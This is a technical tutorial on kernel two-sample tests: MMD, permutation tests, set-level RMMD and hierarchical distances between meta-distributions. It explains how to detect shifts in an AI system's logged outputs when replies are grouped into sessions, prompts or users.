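# Kernel two-sample tests on latent distributions: detecting shifts in an AI system's outputs when batch sizes and nuisance variation differ

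## What is a kernel two-sample test?

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two collections of data come from the same probability distribution. A kernel two-sample test does this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. Because it needs only those similarity scores, it works on long feature vectors, graphs or text, where nobody can write down a plausible formula for the distribution. Most later work builds on the version in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012).

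Suppose the operator of an AI system has a file of outputs from last month and another from today. Each output is one reply, represented by a number such as a quality score or by a vector of features. Today's scores look slightly higher and more spread out. To tell whether the system's behaviour changed, the operator has to know how large a difference chance alone would produce, because two random samples almost never match, even when one unchanged system produced both.

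### Null hypothesis, false alarms and power

Last month's outputs are samples from a distribution P, and today's are samples from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that they differ in some way. A test computes one number from the data, called the test statistic, and reports a shift when that number is too large.

A false alarm (Type I error) is a report of a shift when the null hypothesis is true, and the false-alarm rate is its probability. The operator sets a ceiling on that rate in advance, called the level α and usually 0.05. Power is the probability of reporting a shift when there is one. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2026) defines power for a particular pair of distributions, so the same test can have power near 1 against a jump in the average score and power barely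 above α against a slight change in tone.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. Reporting a shift only when the p-value is at or below α keeps the false-alarm rate to at most α. A p-value of 0.03 means that an unchanged system would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100, not that there is a 3% chance the system is unchanged.

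The t-test also fits this description, but its statistic is a difference in means. It therefore has almost no power to detect a change that makes very good and very bad replies both more common but leaves the average the same. An operator who cannot predict how the system will change wants a statistic that responds to any difference between P and Q.

### From a kernel to a distance between distributions

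The most common kernel for numbers is the Gaussian:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 when the two outputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $h$ sets how fast it falls. For feature vectors, the squared distance between the vectors replaces $(x-y)^2$.

Every kernel is also an inner product of features. For example, the kernel $k(x,y)=xy+x^2y^2$ has the feature vector $(x, x^2)$ for a score x. Multiplying the vectors for x and y entry by entry and adding the results gives $k(x,y)$. The average of the feature vector over a distribution P is called the mean embedding of P, written $\mu_P$. In this example, its entries are the mean score and the mean squared score. The Gaussian kernel's feature vector has infinitely many entries, but we never have to write them out because every calculation below uses only k.

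The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the two mean embeddings, $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert$. Its name comes from an equivalent definition, as the largest amount by which a function's average under P can exceed its average under Q, among all functions of limited size that the kernel can generate. Gretton and colleagues call the function that reaches this maximum the witness function. Its value at any point t is proportional to the average similarity of t to outputs from P, minus the average similarity of t to outputs from Q, so an operator can plot it to see which scores have become rarer and which more common.

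Expanding the squared distance leaves three averages of kernel values:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The formula adds the average similarity among last month's outputs to the average similarity among today's, then subtracts twice the average similarity between last month's outputs and today's. When P = Q, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

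With m outputs from last month and n from today, sample averages replace the expectations:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_b=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

This is the biased form. It includes the similarity of each output to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel and pushes the within-side averages up. The unbiased form leaves out those self-pairs. It counts each remaining pair on a side once, and averages over the m(m−1)/2 pairs from last month and the n(n−1)/2 pairs from today:

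$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

For example, suppose last month's scores are 1, 2 and 3, today's are 4, 5 and 6, and h = 1. The kernel is then 0.607 for scores one apart, 0.135 for scores two apart, 0.011 for scores three apart, and almost zero for scores further apart.

- Within last month there are nine ordered pairs: three self-pairs worth 1, four pairs one apart and two pairs two apart. They sum to 5.697, an average of 0.633. Today's scores have the same spacing and the same average.
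- Across the two sides there are nine pairs: one is one apart, two are two apart, three are three apart, and the other three contribute almost nothing. They sum to 0.911, an average of 0.101.
- The biased squared MMD is 0.633 + 0.633 − 2 × 0.101, or about 1.06.
- Without the self-pairs, each within-side average drops to 2.697/6 = 0.449, and the unbiased squared MMD is about 0.70.

If the same six scores are interleaved, with 1, 3 and 5 on one side and 2, 4 and 6 on the other, the biased form gives 0.11 and the unbiased form gives −0.50. The unbiased estimate of a squared distance can be negative because an estimate that averages zero when P = Q has to fall below zero some of the time. The biased form is never negative, and under the null hypothesis its average is $(1/m+1/n)(1-\bar k)$ for a Gaussian kernel, where $\bar k$ is the expected similarity of two independent outputs. A raw MMD above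 zero is therefore no evidence of a shift. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, warns political scientists that another distance between distributions, the Earth Mover's Distance, has the same upward bias, which researchers can mistake for a real divergence between groups.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

With the kernel $xy+x^2y^2$, a distribution's mean embedding contains only its mean and mean square, so two distributions that agree on both have an MMD of zero, however different their shapes. With a characteristic kernel, different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so the MMD is zero only if P = Q. Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic on ordinary numerical vectors.

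The test is therefore consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed difference between P and Q approaches 1 as both samples grow. But this guarantee covers only differences that the representation records. If the operator reduces each reply to its length, no kernel on lengths can detect a change in tone that doesn't affect length.

Consistency also does not guarantee power at any given sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that works against every two-sample test. Suppose we draw 10,000 outputs from P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of those 10,000 at random. P and Q can be very different, since P may be continuous while Q takes at most 10,000 values. Yet 100 draws from Q contain no repeat about 61% of the time, and in that case they are equivalent to 100 draws from P. Any guarantee of power at a fixed sample size therefore needs an assumption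 about the kind of change to expect.

Faster approximations of the test can lose even the large-sample guarantee. A popular one replaces the infinite feature vector with a finite number of randomly chosen waves. Choi and Kim prove that if the number of waves stays fixed, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the test's power stays close to α no matter how much data is collected. Letting the number of waves grow with the data restores consistency.

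### Bandwidth and power

The six scores also illustrate the effect of the bandwidth h. With h = 0.1, any two different scores have a similarity of practically zero, so only each score's similarity to itself contributes to the biased squared MMD. The result is 0.667 for every way of dividing the scores into two groups of three, so the test can't distinguish the real division from the others. With h = 100, the kernel is nearly flat and the squared MMD shrinks to roughly the squared difference in means divided by h². The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic at that bandwidth, but in practice the test just compares means.

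For equal samples of n outputs a side, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, give the large-sample approximation

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{c}{\sqrt n\,\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when P and Q differ, and c is the rejection threshold for n times the squared MMD. With plenty of data the first term dominates. The best kernel is then the one with the largest ratio of MMD² to σ, and which kernel that is depends on the shift, which the operator does not know.

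The bandwidth h is usually set by the median heuristic, as the median distance between pairs of outputs in the pooled data (2 for the six scores). *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compares six bandwidths in a related test, at sample sizes from 200 to 2,000. The median was broadly competitive with the best fixed value, while the smallest and largest, 0.1 and 10, had noticeably lower power. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016) report in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that the heuristic fails when P and Q differ on a scale unlike that of their overall variation. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) finds this pattern in simulations. For large shifts in the mean, the heuristic picked almost the same bandwidth as a procedure that maximises power, but for a change in variance it picked one that was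 too wide. A rare, narrow failure in an otherwise varied stream of replies is closer to the change in variance. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) caution in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that the MMD might miss subtle or localised differences, so they build tests on other distances.

Searching for a better kernel on the data used for the test can push the false-alarm rate far above its intended level, because the search magnifies chance differences. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training a neural-network kernel on one part of the data and running the test on the rest. The median heuristic needs no such split because the median of the pooled distances doesn't depend on which output carries which label.

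### The permutation test

A threshold for the MMD has to come from somewhere. Under the null hypothesis its distribution depends on P, which is unknown, so there is no table to consult. Gretton and colleagues derive one threshold that is valid for every P, but it is very cautious. For 100 outputs a side and α = 0.05 it puts the bar for the biased squared MMD at about 0.24, when the average under the null hypothesis is at most 0.02. Most users now run a permutation test, which builds the threshold from the data:

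1. Fix the kernel, the rule for the bandwidth and the level α.
2. Compute the statistic T with the real labels, "last month" and "today".
3. Pool all m + n outputs and shuffle the labels at random, keeping m of one and n of the other. Recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least T. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(1 + B). Report a shift if it is at or below α.

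Shuffling the labels takes little computation because it does not change the kernel values. The operator computes them once, then re-sorts them into "within" and "across" for each shuffle. One worked case in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) uses 2,000 shuffles with 70 points in each sample, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001.

There are only 20 ways to label three of the six scores "last month", so the test can try them all instead of using random shuffles. The real labelling and the one with the two labels swapped both give 1.06, and the next highest value is 0.73. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, so the operator cannot report a shift at the 0.05 level even though the two groups do not overlap. With four scores in each group, there would be 70 labellings and the smallest possible p-value would be 2/70, about 0.03.

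The test is valid because of exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. If every output on both sides is an independent draw from the same distribution, the pooled outputs are exchangeable. Under the null hypothesis, if we know the six scores but not which side each came from, all 20 labellings are equally likely to be the real one. The chance that the real one is among the two with the highest statistic is exactly 2 in 20, if no other labelling ties with them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the general result: for any sample size and any statistic chosen before seeing the data, the probability of a p-value at or below α is at most α.

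Statisticians call this property exactness in finite samples. The false-alarm rate can still be below α when few labellings exist. With three scores a side, it is 10% at α = 0.10 and zero at α = 0.05. The argument doesn't depend on the kernel or the shape of P, so a badly chosen bandwidth reduces power but doesn't affect the false-alarm rate. Hemerik and Goeman prove in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) that the guarantee also holds when the test draws B random shuffles instead of listing every labelling. This requires the "+1" in step 5, which counts the real labelling as one of the candidates. Without it, the p-value could be zero under the null hypothesis.

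### More outputs on one side than the other

An operator often has far more old outputs than new ones, say 10,000 from last month and 20 from today. The argument above doesn't require m and n to be equal. Each shuffle keeps 10,000 labels of one kind and 20 of the other, and all such labellings are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Every shuffled statistic also has the same upward bias as the real one.

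If the operator split last month's 10,000 outputs into random halves and used the distance between them as the yardstick for today's outputs, almost any batch of 20 would seem to have shifted. By the bias formula, the average squared MMD without any shift is proportional to 0.0004 for 5,000 outputs against 5,000, but to 0.0501 for 10,000 against 20, about 125 times as much. Hung also objects to half-splitting because the null distribution of the distance depends on both sample sizes.

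Unequal sample sizes do affect power, which is limited mainly by the smaller sample. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, show that when P = Q the spread of the unbiased statistic is proportional to 1/m + 1/n in large samples. With 20 outputs from today, going from 20 old outputs to an unlimited supply only halves that spread. The extra old outputs can still be worth keeping, because discarding them to equalize the sizes loses power without improving validity. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland used a learned kernel to compare CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a smaller set built to resemble it. With eight CIFAR-10 images for every CIFAR-10.1 image, the procedure that kept the unequal sizes throughout reached a power of 0.999, compared with 0.821 for one that saw the same training images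 but worked with equal-sized samples.

### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that the outputs are independent draws, last month's from a distribution P and today's from a distribution Q. Gretton and colleagues include this assumption in their statement of the problem. The permutation test requires slightly less, because exchangeable outputs need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of two binary digits that disagree three times out of four, which are dependent but can be swapped without changing their joint distribution. But when the system has not changed, individual outputs must be interchangeable across the whole pool. Twenty replies from a single session, on one topic and to one user, are not interchangeable with twenty replies from twenty different sessions, since each session may have its own distribution.

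## What changes when each set has its own latent distribution?

Replies from one session usually resemble each other more than replies from different sessions do, because they share a user, a topic and often a list of instructions. A test can allow for this by treating the session, rather than the reply, as its unit of data. Bellot and van der Schaar (2021), in *Application of Kernel Hypothesis Testing on Set-valued Data*, developed kernel tests that do this. In their main example, each patient has a few measurements from irregular dates, and a researcher wants to know whether treated patients differ from untreated ones. For an AI system, sessions take the place of patients and replies take the place of measurements. A group of outputs that belong together is called a set, and its size, $n_i$, is the number of outputs in set $i$.

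### Two levels of sampling

In this model a meta-distribution $\mathcal M_P$ produces a latent distribution $P_i$ for each set, and $P_i$ then produces that set's outputs:

$$P_i\sim\mathcal M_P,\qquad x_{i1},\dots,x_{in_i}\sim P_i\ \text{ independently},\qquad i=1,\dots,N$$

$P_i$ describes the replies that session i would produce if it went on indefinitely. It is latent because the operator sees only the $n_i$ outputs drawn from it. For example, if each output is classified only as a refusal or not, $P_i$ is determined by one number, the probability $p_i$ that the system refuses a request in session i. $\mathcal M_P$, which is a distribution over distributions, then describes how $p_i$ varies between sessions.

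Last month's N sets form one collection. Today's M sets form another, with latent distributions $Q_j$ from a meta-distribution $\mathcal M_Q$. The null hypothesis is

$$\mathcal M_P=\mathcal M_Q$$

Under this null hypothesis, each session can have a different latent distribution. One strange session today is evidence of a shift only if such sessions have become more or less common. But the meta-distribution depends on the users as well as the system, so a new mix of topics can make the null hypothesis false even if the system hasn't changed.

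The model also assumes that outputs within a set are independent draws. Bellot and van der Schaar consider this adequate for sparse, irregular data such as primary care records, but not for frequently sampled time series. A conversation is more like a frequently sampled series, since each reply builds on earlier ones. A permutation test that keeps sets whole is still valid under this dependence, because controlling its false-alarm rate only requires the sets to be interchangeable. But twenty replies from one conversation usually provide less information about $P_i$ than twenty independent draws would.

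### Equal averages, different sessions

A pooled test ignores which set each output came from and treats every output as an independent draw. If all the sets have the same size, its null hypothesis is that the average latent distributions, $\bar P=\mathbb E[P_i]$ and $\bar Q=\mathbb E[Q_j]$, are equal. Equal meta-distributions have equal averages, but the converse is false.

Suppose that in collection A every session refuses each request with probability 0.5, while in collection B half the sessions refuse every request and half refuse none. The overall refusal rate is 50% in both, so the pooled null is true. But the set-level null is false, because A's meta-distribution puts all its weight on p = 0.5 while B's splits it equally between p = 0 and p = 1. Users would notice the difference, since half of those in collection B would have every request refused.

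With 20 requests per session, the difference is easy to see. A session in A has between 6 and 14 refusals about 96% of the time, while a session in B has either 0 or 20. With one request per session, each collection is a series of fair coin flips, and no test can tell them apart. When the pooled distributions agree, the only evidence of a shift is in how outputs from the same set are related, so at least some sets must contain two or more outputs.

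Ignoring the sets can also produce false alarms. Suppose both collections are like B, each with ten sessions of 20 requests, so nothing has changed. Just over half the time, the number of always-refusing sessions will differ between the collections by at least two, which is a gap of at least 40 refusals. If the 200 requests in each collection were independent, a gap above 20 would be rare, so a gap of 40 is far beyond the pooled test's rejection threshold. The test's false-alarm rate is therefore above 50% at a nominal level of 0.05.

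### From sets to a test statistic

The set-level test uses one kernel for outputs and another for sets. The inner kernel k compares outputs, as in the ordinary test, and gives each set an estimated mean embedding

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{s=1}^{n_i}\phi(x_{is})$$

where φ(x) is the feature vector of k. The true embedding would average over the whole of $P_i$, and the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_i}$. The outer kernel K then compares two sets through their embeddings:

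$$K(\hat\mu_i,\hat\mu_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2}{2H^2}\right)$$

The distance in the numerator is the MMD between the two sets, and H is the outer bandwidth.

From here on, the calculation is an MMD with sets in place of outputs and K in place of k. Bellot and van der Schaar call their statistic the RMMD, where R stands for "robust":

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RMMD}}^2=\sum_{i,j=1}^{N}w_iw_jK(\hat\mu_{P_i},\hat\mu_{P_j})+\sum_{i,j=1}^{M}v_iv_jK(\hat\mu_{Q_i},\hat\mu_{Q_j})-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_iv_jK(\hat\mu_{P_i},\hat\mu_{Q_j})$$

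The weights $w_i$ sum to 1, as do the weights $v_j$. With equal weights, 1/N and 1/M, every set counts the same. Bellot and van der Schaar recommend weights proportional to set size, $w_i=n_i/\sum_l n_l$, because larger sets have more precise embeddings. Either way, the sums include each set's similarity to itself, so the statistic is biased upward, like the biased MMD.

A simpler outer kernel would be the inner product of two embeddings, which is the average similarity between an output from one set and an output from the other. But that choice would discard the set structure. Averaging the embeddings of all the latent distributions gives the embedding of the average distribution, so the squared distance between the collections would become

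$$\lVert\mathbb E\,\mu_{P_i}-\mathbb E\,\mu_{Q_j}\rVert^2=\mathrm{MMD}^2(\bar P,\bar Q)$$

This is the pooled distance, and it is zero for collections A and B. Bellot and van der Schaar say only that kernels of this kind are "not known to be characteristic", but the refusal example proves that these kernels are not characteristic on distributions of distributions.

The Gaussian outer kernel avoids the problem because it is not linear in the embeddings. Suppose each session's embedding is its refusal rate, the sessions are long enough to measure that rate exactly, and H = 0.5. Two sessions from A have a similarity of 1. Two sessions from B are identical half the time and one unit apart otherwise, so their average similarity is 0.568. A session from A and a session from B are always half a unit apart, so their similarity is 0.607. The squared distance between the collections is 1 + 0.568 −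 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35.

Bellot and van der Schaar rely on a theorem by Christmann and Steinwart that covers the general case. If the outputs lie in a compact space (for numerical vectors, a closed and bounded region) and both kernels are Gaussian, the distance is zero only when the two meta-distributions are equal. Bellot and van der Schaar's proof that the test is consistent needs both the number of sets and the set sizes to grow.

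### The algorithm

Computing K exactly for one pair of sets takes a kernel evaluation for every pair of outputs in them, which is slow for large files. Bellot and van der Schaar instead approximate the inner kernel with D random waves, known as random Fourier features:

$$\phi(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\bigl(\cos(\omega_1\cdot x+b_1),\dots,\cos(\omega_D\cdot x+b_D)\bigr)$$

Each frequency ω comes from a normal distribution with variance $1/h^2$, where h is the inner bandwidth, and each offset b is uniform between 0 and 2π. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the Gaussian kernel because, for scores x and y,

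$$2\,\mathbb E\bigl[\cos(\omega x+b)\cos(\omega y+b)\bigr]=\mathbb E\cos(\omega(x-y))=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

Averaging over the offsets gives the first equality, and averaging over the frequencies gives the second.

In an appendix to the preprint version, Bellot and van der Schaar (2019) list the steps of the test. With the details of the shuffle filled in, an operator would do the following:

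1. Draw D frequencies and offsets, and use the same ones for every set. Average the D features over the outputs in each set. A set of 5 outputs and a set of 50 outputs both become a vector of D numbers.
2. Give each set a weight proportional to its size, scaled so that the weights in each collection sum to 1.
3. Compute K for every pair of sets and combine the values into the RMMD statistic.
4. Shuffle the labels "last month" and "today" among the sets, keeping N of one and M of the other. Each set keeps its own outputs, embedding and size. Rescale the weights within the two shuffled groups and recompute the statistic.
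5. Repeat step 4 B times and compute the p-value as in the ordinary permutation test.

Bellot and van der Schaar write that the test should reject when the statistic exceeds the α quantile of the shuffled values. They must mean the 1 − α quantile, since at α = 0.05 about 95% of the shuffled values lie above the α quantile.

The labels have to be shuffled across whole sets because the sets are the exchangeable units. Outputs generally share a latent distribution only with other outputs from the same set, so moving single outputs between sets changes their joint distribution. If an operator did that to collection B, nearly every shuffled session would have a refusal rate near 50%, and the threshold would be based on sessions that the system never produces. Shuffling whole sets leaves every session intact, but it still requires set sizes to arise in the same way on both sides of the comparison,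 because each set keeps its size when its label changes.

Bellot and van der Schaar use 50 features and report no significant improvement from using more. But the averages of 50 features cannot distinguish every pair of distributions, so the theorem about characteristic kernels does not strictly apply to the test as they run it. In their convergence argument, the number of features grows. Choi and Kim show that when the ordinary test uses a fixed number of features, some differences remain almost undetectable however much data there is, so this limitation may matter when the expected shift is subtle.

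### Choosing two bandwidths

The inner bandwidth h determines which differences between replies affect a set's embedding. The outer bandwidth H determines how far apart two embeddings must be for the test to treat the sets as dissimilar. Both can greatly affect the result. In the refusal example, raising H from 0.5 to 1 reduces the squared distance between A and B from 0.35 to 0.04.

Bellot and van der Schaar choose the pair of bandwidths with the highest estimated power. Their large-sample approximation of power has the same form as the one for the ordinary test, except that the sample size is the number of sets. The best bandwidths therefore maximise the ratio of RMMD² to σ, where σ again measures how much the statistic varies from sample to sample when there is a shift.

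They estimate that ratio on a training split. They centre the grid for h on the median squared distance between outputs. For each h, they compute the features and try a grid of outer bandwidths around the median squared distance between those features. They then run the test with the pair that gives the highest ratio, using only the held-out split, for the same reason that Liu and colleagues split their data.

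For an AI system's logs, the operator should assign whole sets to the training part or the test part. If half of each session's replies went to each part, a chance imbalance between the samples would appear in both. For example, if last month's sample happened to contain more coding sessions than today's, the search could choose bandwidths that emphasise coding, and the test part would have the same imbalance. Splitting by set avoids this, but an even split of 40 sets on each side leaves only 20 on each side for the test. An operator with few sets could instead use the median heuristic for both bandwidths, which needs no split.

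### An example with one score per output

A model with a single number per output makes the two levels easy to calculate with. Suppose each reply receives a quality score. The mean score $\theta_i$ varies from set to set with variance 0.25, and scores within a set vary around that mean with variance 1:

$$\theta_i\sim N(0,\,0.25),\qquad x_{is}\sim N(\theta_i,\,1)$$

The inner embedding is just the set's average score, $\bar x_i$, which corresponds to the inner kernel k(x, y) = xy. The outer kernel is Gaussian with H = 1:

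$$K(\bar x_i,\bar x_j)=\exp\left(-\frac{(\bar x_i-\bar x_j)^2}{2}\right)$$

Differences between sets account for 0.25 of a total variance of 1.25, so two scores from the same set have a correlation of 0.2. The observed average $\bar x_i$ of a set of $n_i$ outputs has variance $0.25+1/n_i$, which is 0.45 for 5 outputs and 0.27 for 50, compared with 0.25 for the latent mean.

In an example with three sets on each side, of sizes 5, 10 and 5, last month's set averages are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and today's are 1, 1.5 and 2. With equal weights, the average similarity is 0.860 within each side and 0.376 across the two sides, so the squared RMMD is 2 × 0.860 − 2 × 0.376, or about 0.97. With weights proportional to size, the middle set on each side gets half the weight, and the squared RMMD is about 1.05.

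With three sets on each side, the p-value can't go below 0.10, just as with three scores on each side in the ordinary test. The operator has 40 scores but can't report a shift at the 0.05 level, and couldn't even with a thousand scores in each set.

The population distances also have simple formulas. If the difference between two set means is normal with mean δ and variance v, the expected similarity is

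$$\mathbb E\,K=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}\exp\left(-\frac{\delta^2}{2(1+v)}\right)$$

If the latent means are known exactly, v = 0.5 for two sets drawn from the model above. If every set mean rises by δ = 0.5, the squared distance between the two meta-distributions is $\frac{2}{\sqrt{1.5}}(1-e^{-\delta^2/3})$, or about 0.13.

Suppose the system changes so that scores vary less within a session and more between sessions. Set means now have variance 1, and scores within a set have variance 0.25. Individual scores still follow N(0, 1.25), so the pooled distance is zero and a pooled test would miss the shift. The same formula gives a squared set-level distance of 0.816 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.667, or about 0.06.

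This version of the test is not characteristic because the embedding is only an average. If scores within each set varied more but the latent means stayed the same, the population distance would be zero, and the change could affect the statistic only by making the observed averages noisier.

### Other distances between distributions of distributions

Several other measures of how far apart two meta-distributions are start from the Wasserstein distance. For two distributions of outputs, this is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance is the smallest average Wasserstein distance between partners when sets in one collection are matched with sets in the other. In the refusal example, every session in A is 0.5 away from every session in B, so this distance is 0.5.

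The distance is very hard to estimate, even when the N latent distributions used in the estimate are known exactly. In that setting, Catalano and Lavenant (2024), in *Hierarchical Integral Probability Metrics*, prove that the expected error shrinks more slowly than any power of N for the Dirichlet process, a standard model of random distributions. Their general upper bound is proportional to log log N / log N, which falls by only about 43% as N grows from 100 to a million, whereas an error proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ would fall a hundredfold. Computing the estimate also takes many operations, on the order of $N^2n\log n+N^3\log N$ for scalar outputs with N sets on each side and n outputs per set.

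Catalano and Lavenant therefore propose the hierarchical integral probability metric. For a function f on outputs, each set yields one number, the average of f over its outputs. The metric compares the two resulting lists of numbers by their Wasserstein distance and takes the largest value over a class of functions:

$$d(\mathcal M_P,\mathcal M_Q)=\sup_{f}\,W\bigl(\text{law of }P_i(f),\ \text{law of }Q_j(f)\bigr)$$

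Here W is the Wasserstein distance and $P_i(f)$ is the average of f under $P_i$. In the refusal example, the function that equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise gives a distance of 0.5, the same as the Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance. They also prove that this metric is never smaller than the corresponding distance between the pooled distributions, so a difference between the pooled distributions always implies a set-level difference.

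For functions that change no faster than their input (the 1-Lipschitz class) and scalar outputs, the expected error is at most a constant times $N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/2}$. In $d$ dimensions, when $d > 2$, the bound weakens to $N^{-1/d}+n^{-1/d}$. For feature vectors with 100 entries, halving the bound would take $2^{100}$ times as many sets and outputs. Finding the largest value is also difficult. Catalano and Lavenant use gradient ascent from several random starting points, which is not guaranteed to reach the maximum, and implement it only for scalar outputs.

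The vertical sliced Wasserstein distance replaces that search with an average over random functions. Akbari, Moradipari and colleagues (2026), in *Vertical Sliced Wasserstein Distances for Meta-Measures*, draw a smooth random function, average it over each set, sort the resulting averages within each collection, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sorted lists. They repeat this for many functions and combine the results. They build the functions from random Fourier features, so the method can start from the same kind of set embedding as the RMMD and differs mainly in how it compares the collections.

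This makes it fast. In one comparison of image collections by Akbari and colleagues, it took 67 milliseconds, while the exact Wasserstein over Wasserstein distance took 669 seconds. The exponents in their error bounds do not depend on the dimension of the outputs, which is an advantage for feature vectors. But for the version based on squared distances, the worst-case error shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of sets. This is slower than the $N^{-1/2}$ rate of the hierarchical metric on scalar outputs. Using a finite number of random functions adds further error.

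An operator could use any of these distances in step 3 of the algorithm and still get a threshold by shuffling whole sets, because the permutation argument works for any statistic. But none of them gives access to the latent distributions, so in practice they all use estimates from the $n_i$ outputs in each set, as the RMMD does. The error bounds for the hierarchical and vertical sliced distances therefore contain a separate term for set size, which does not shrink as the operator collects more sets.

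## What should count as a set in an AI system's logs?

An operator can group the same log of replies by prompt, session, user, agent run or day. The choice determines what each latent distribution describes, and therefore which shifts the set-level test can find. It also affects whether the test keeps its stated false-alarm rate, because shuffling whole sets is valid only if the sets are exchangeable.

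### What each grouping can reveal

| Set | What its latent distribution describes | A shift it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All replies to one prompt | The replies the system would give if it received that prompt again and again | Answers to some prompts become less consistent |
| A session | The replies that session would produce if it went on | A fault degrades some sessions and spares the rest |
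| A user | The replies that user gets across sessions | The system starts to serve some users much worse than others |
| An agent run | The steps of one attempt at a task | More runs get stuck in a loop |
| A day's traffic | All replies under that day's conditions | A day falls outside the normal range of days |

Replies to a single prompt best fit the model's assumption of independent draws, as long as each request starts in a fresh context. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychology research, says that such replies may be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but that counting them as separate participants inflates the sample size. Fifty replies to one prompt are fifty draws from one $P_i$, so they don't show how $P_i$ varies between prompts.

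Prompts sent in fresh contexts also cannot trigger a fault that depends on a session's history. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026. The company wanted Claude Code, its coding agent, to discard old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the users' complaints at first. If each session is treated as a set, the bug would appear as a new group of sessions with unusual latent distributions.

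An earlier fault at Anthropic also persisted within sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025) points out that routing was "sticky", so affected sessions stayed affected. If the error had struck 16% of requests at random, the pooled distribution of replies could have been the same, but every session would have become slightly worse instead of some becoming much worse.

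Grouping logs by user suits settings that persist between sessions. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Users could change it back, but most didn't. Grouping by session could show that some sessions ran at high effort and others at medium, but not that the same users always got medium.

Agent runs vary a lot even when nothing has changed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 runs of coding agents on four scientific tasks, varying the model, the time limit and other settings. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between repeated runs of the same configuration. An operator who treated the steps of a few runs as independent could easily mistake this variation for a change in the agent. If the log holds only one final score per run, each run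 is a single output, and the natural set is all runs of one task.

Treating a day's traffic as one set of replies hides differences between sessions, such as the one in the refusal example, because the set's embedding averages over all the sessions.

### What happens when a test ignores the sets

Counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent replicates is a mistake known as pseudoreplication. Its effect depends on the correlation ρ between two outputs from the same set. If each output has variance σ², the average of n outputs has variance

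$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x_i)=\frac{1}{n^2}\bigl[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

In the middle expression, the first term comes from the n outputs and the second from the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different outputs. Independent outputs would give σ²/n, so the sets inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this effect in arguing that researchers should analyse evaluations item by item instead of pooling repeated answers.

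The earlier example with one quality score per output is what *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calls a random-intercept model. All scores in a set share an offset, so every pair within the set has the same correlation, here 0.2. With sets of 50, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. Direct calculation gives the same ratio, since the average of a set has variance 0.27, while independence would imply 1.25/50 = 0.025.

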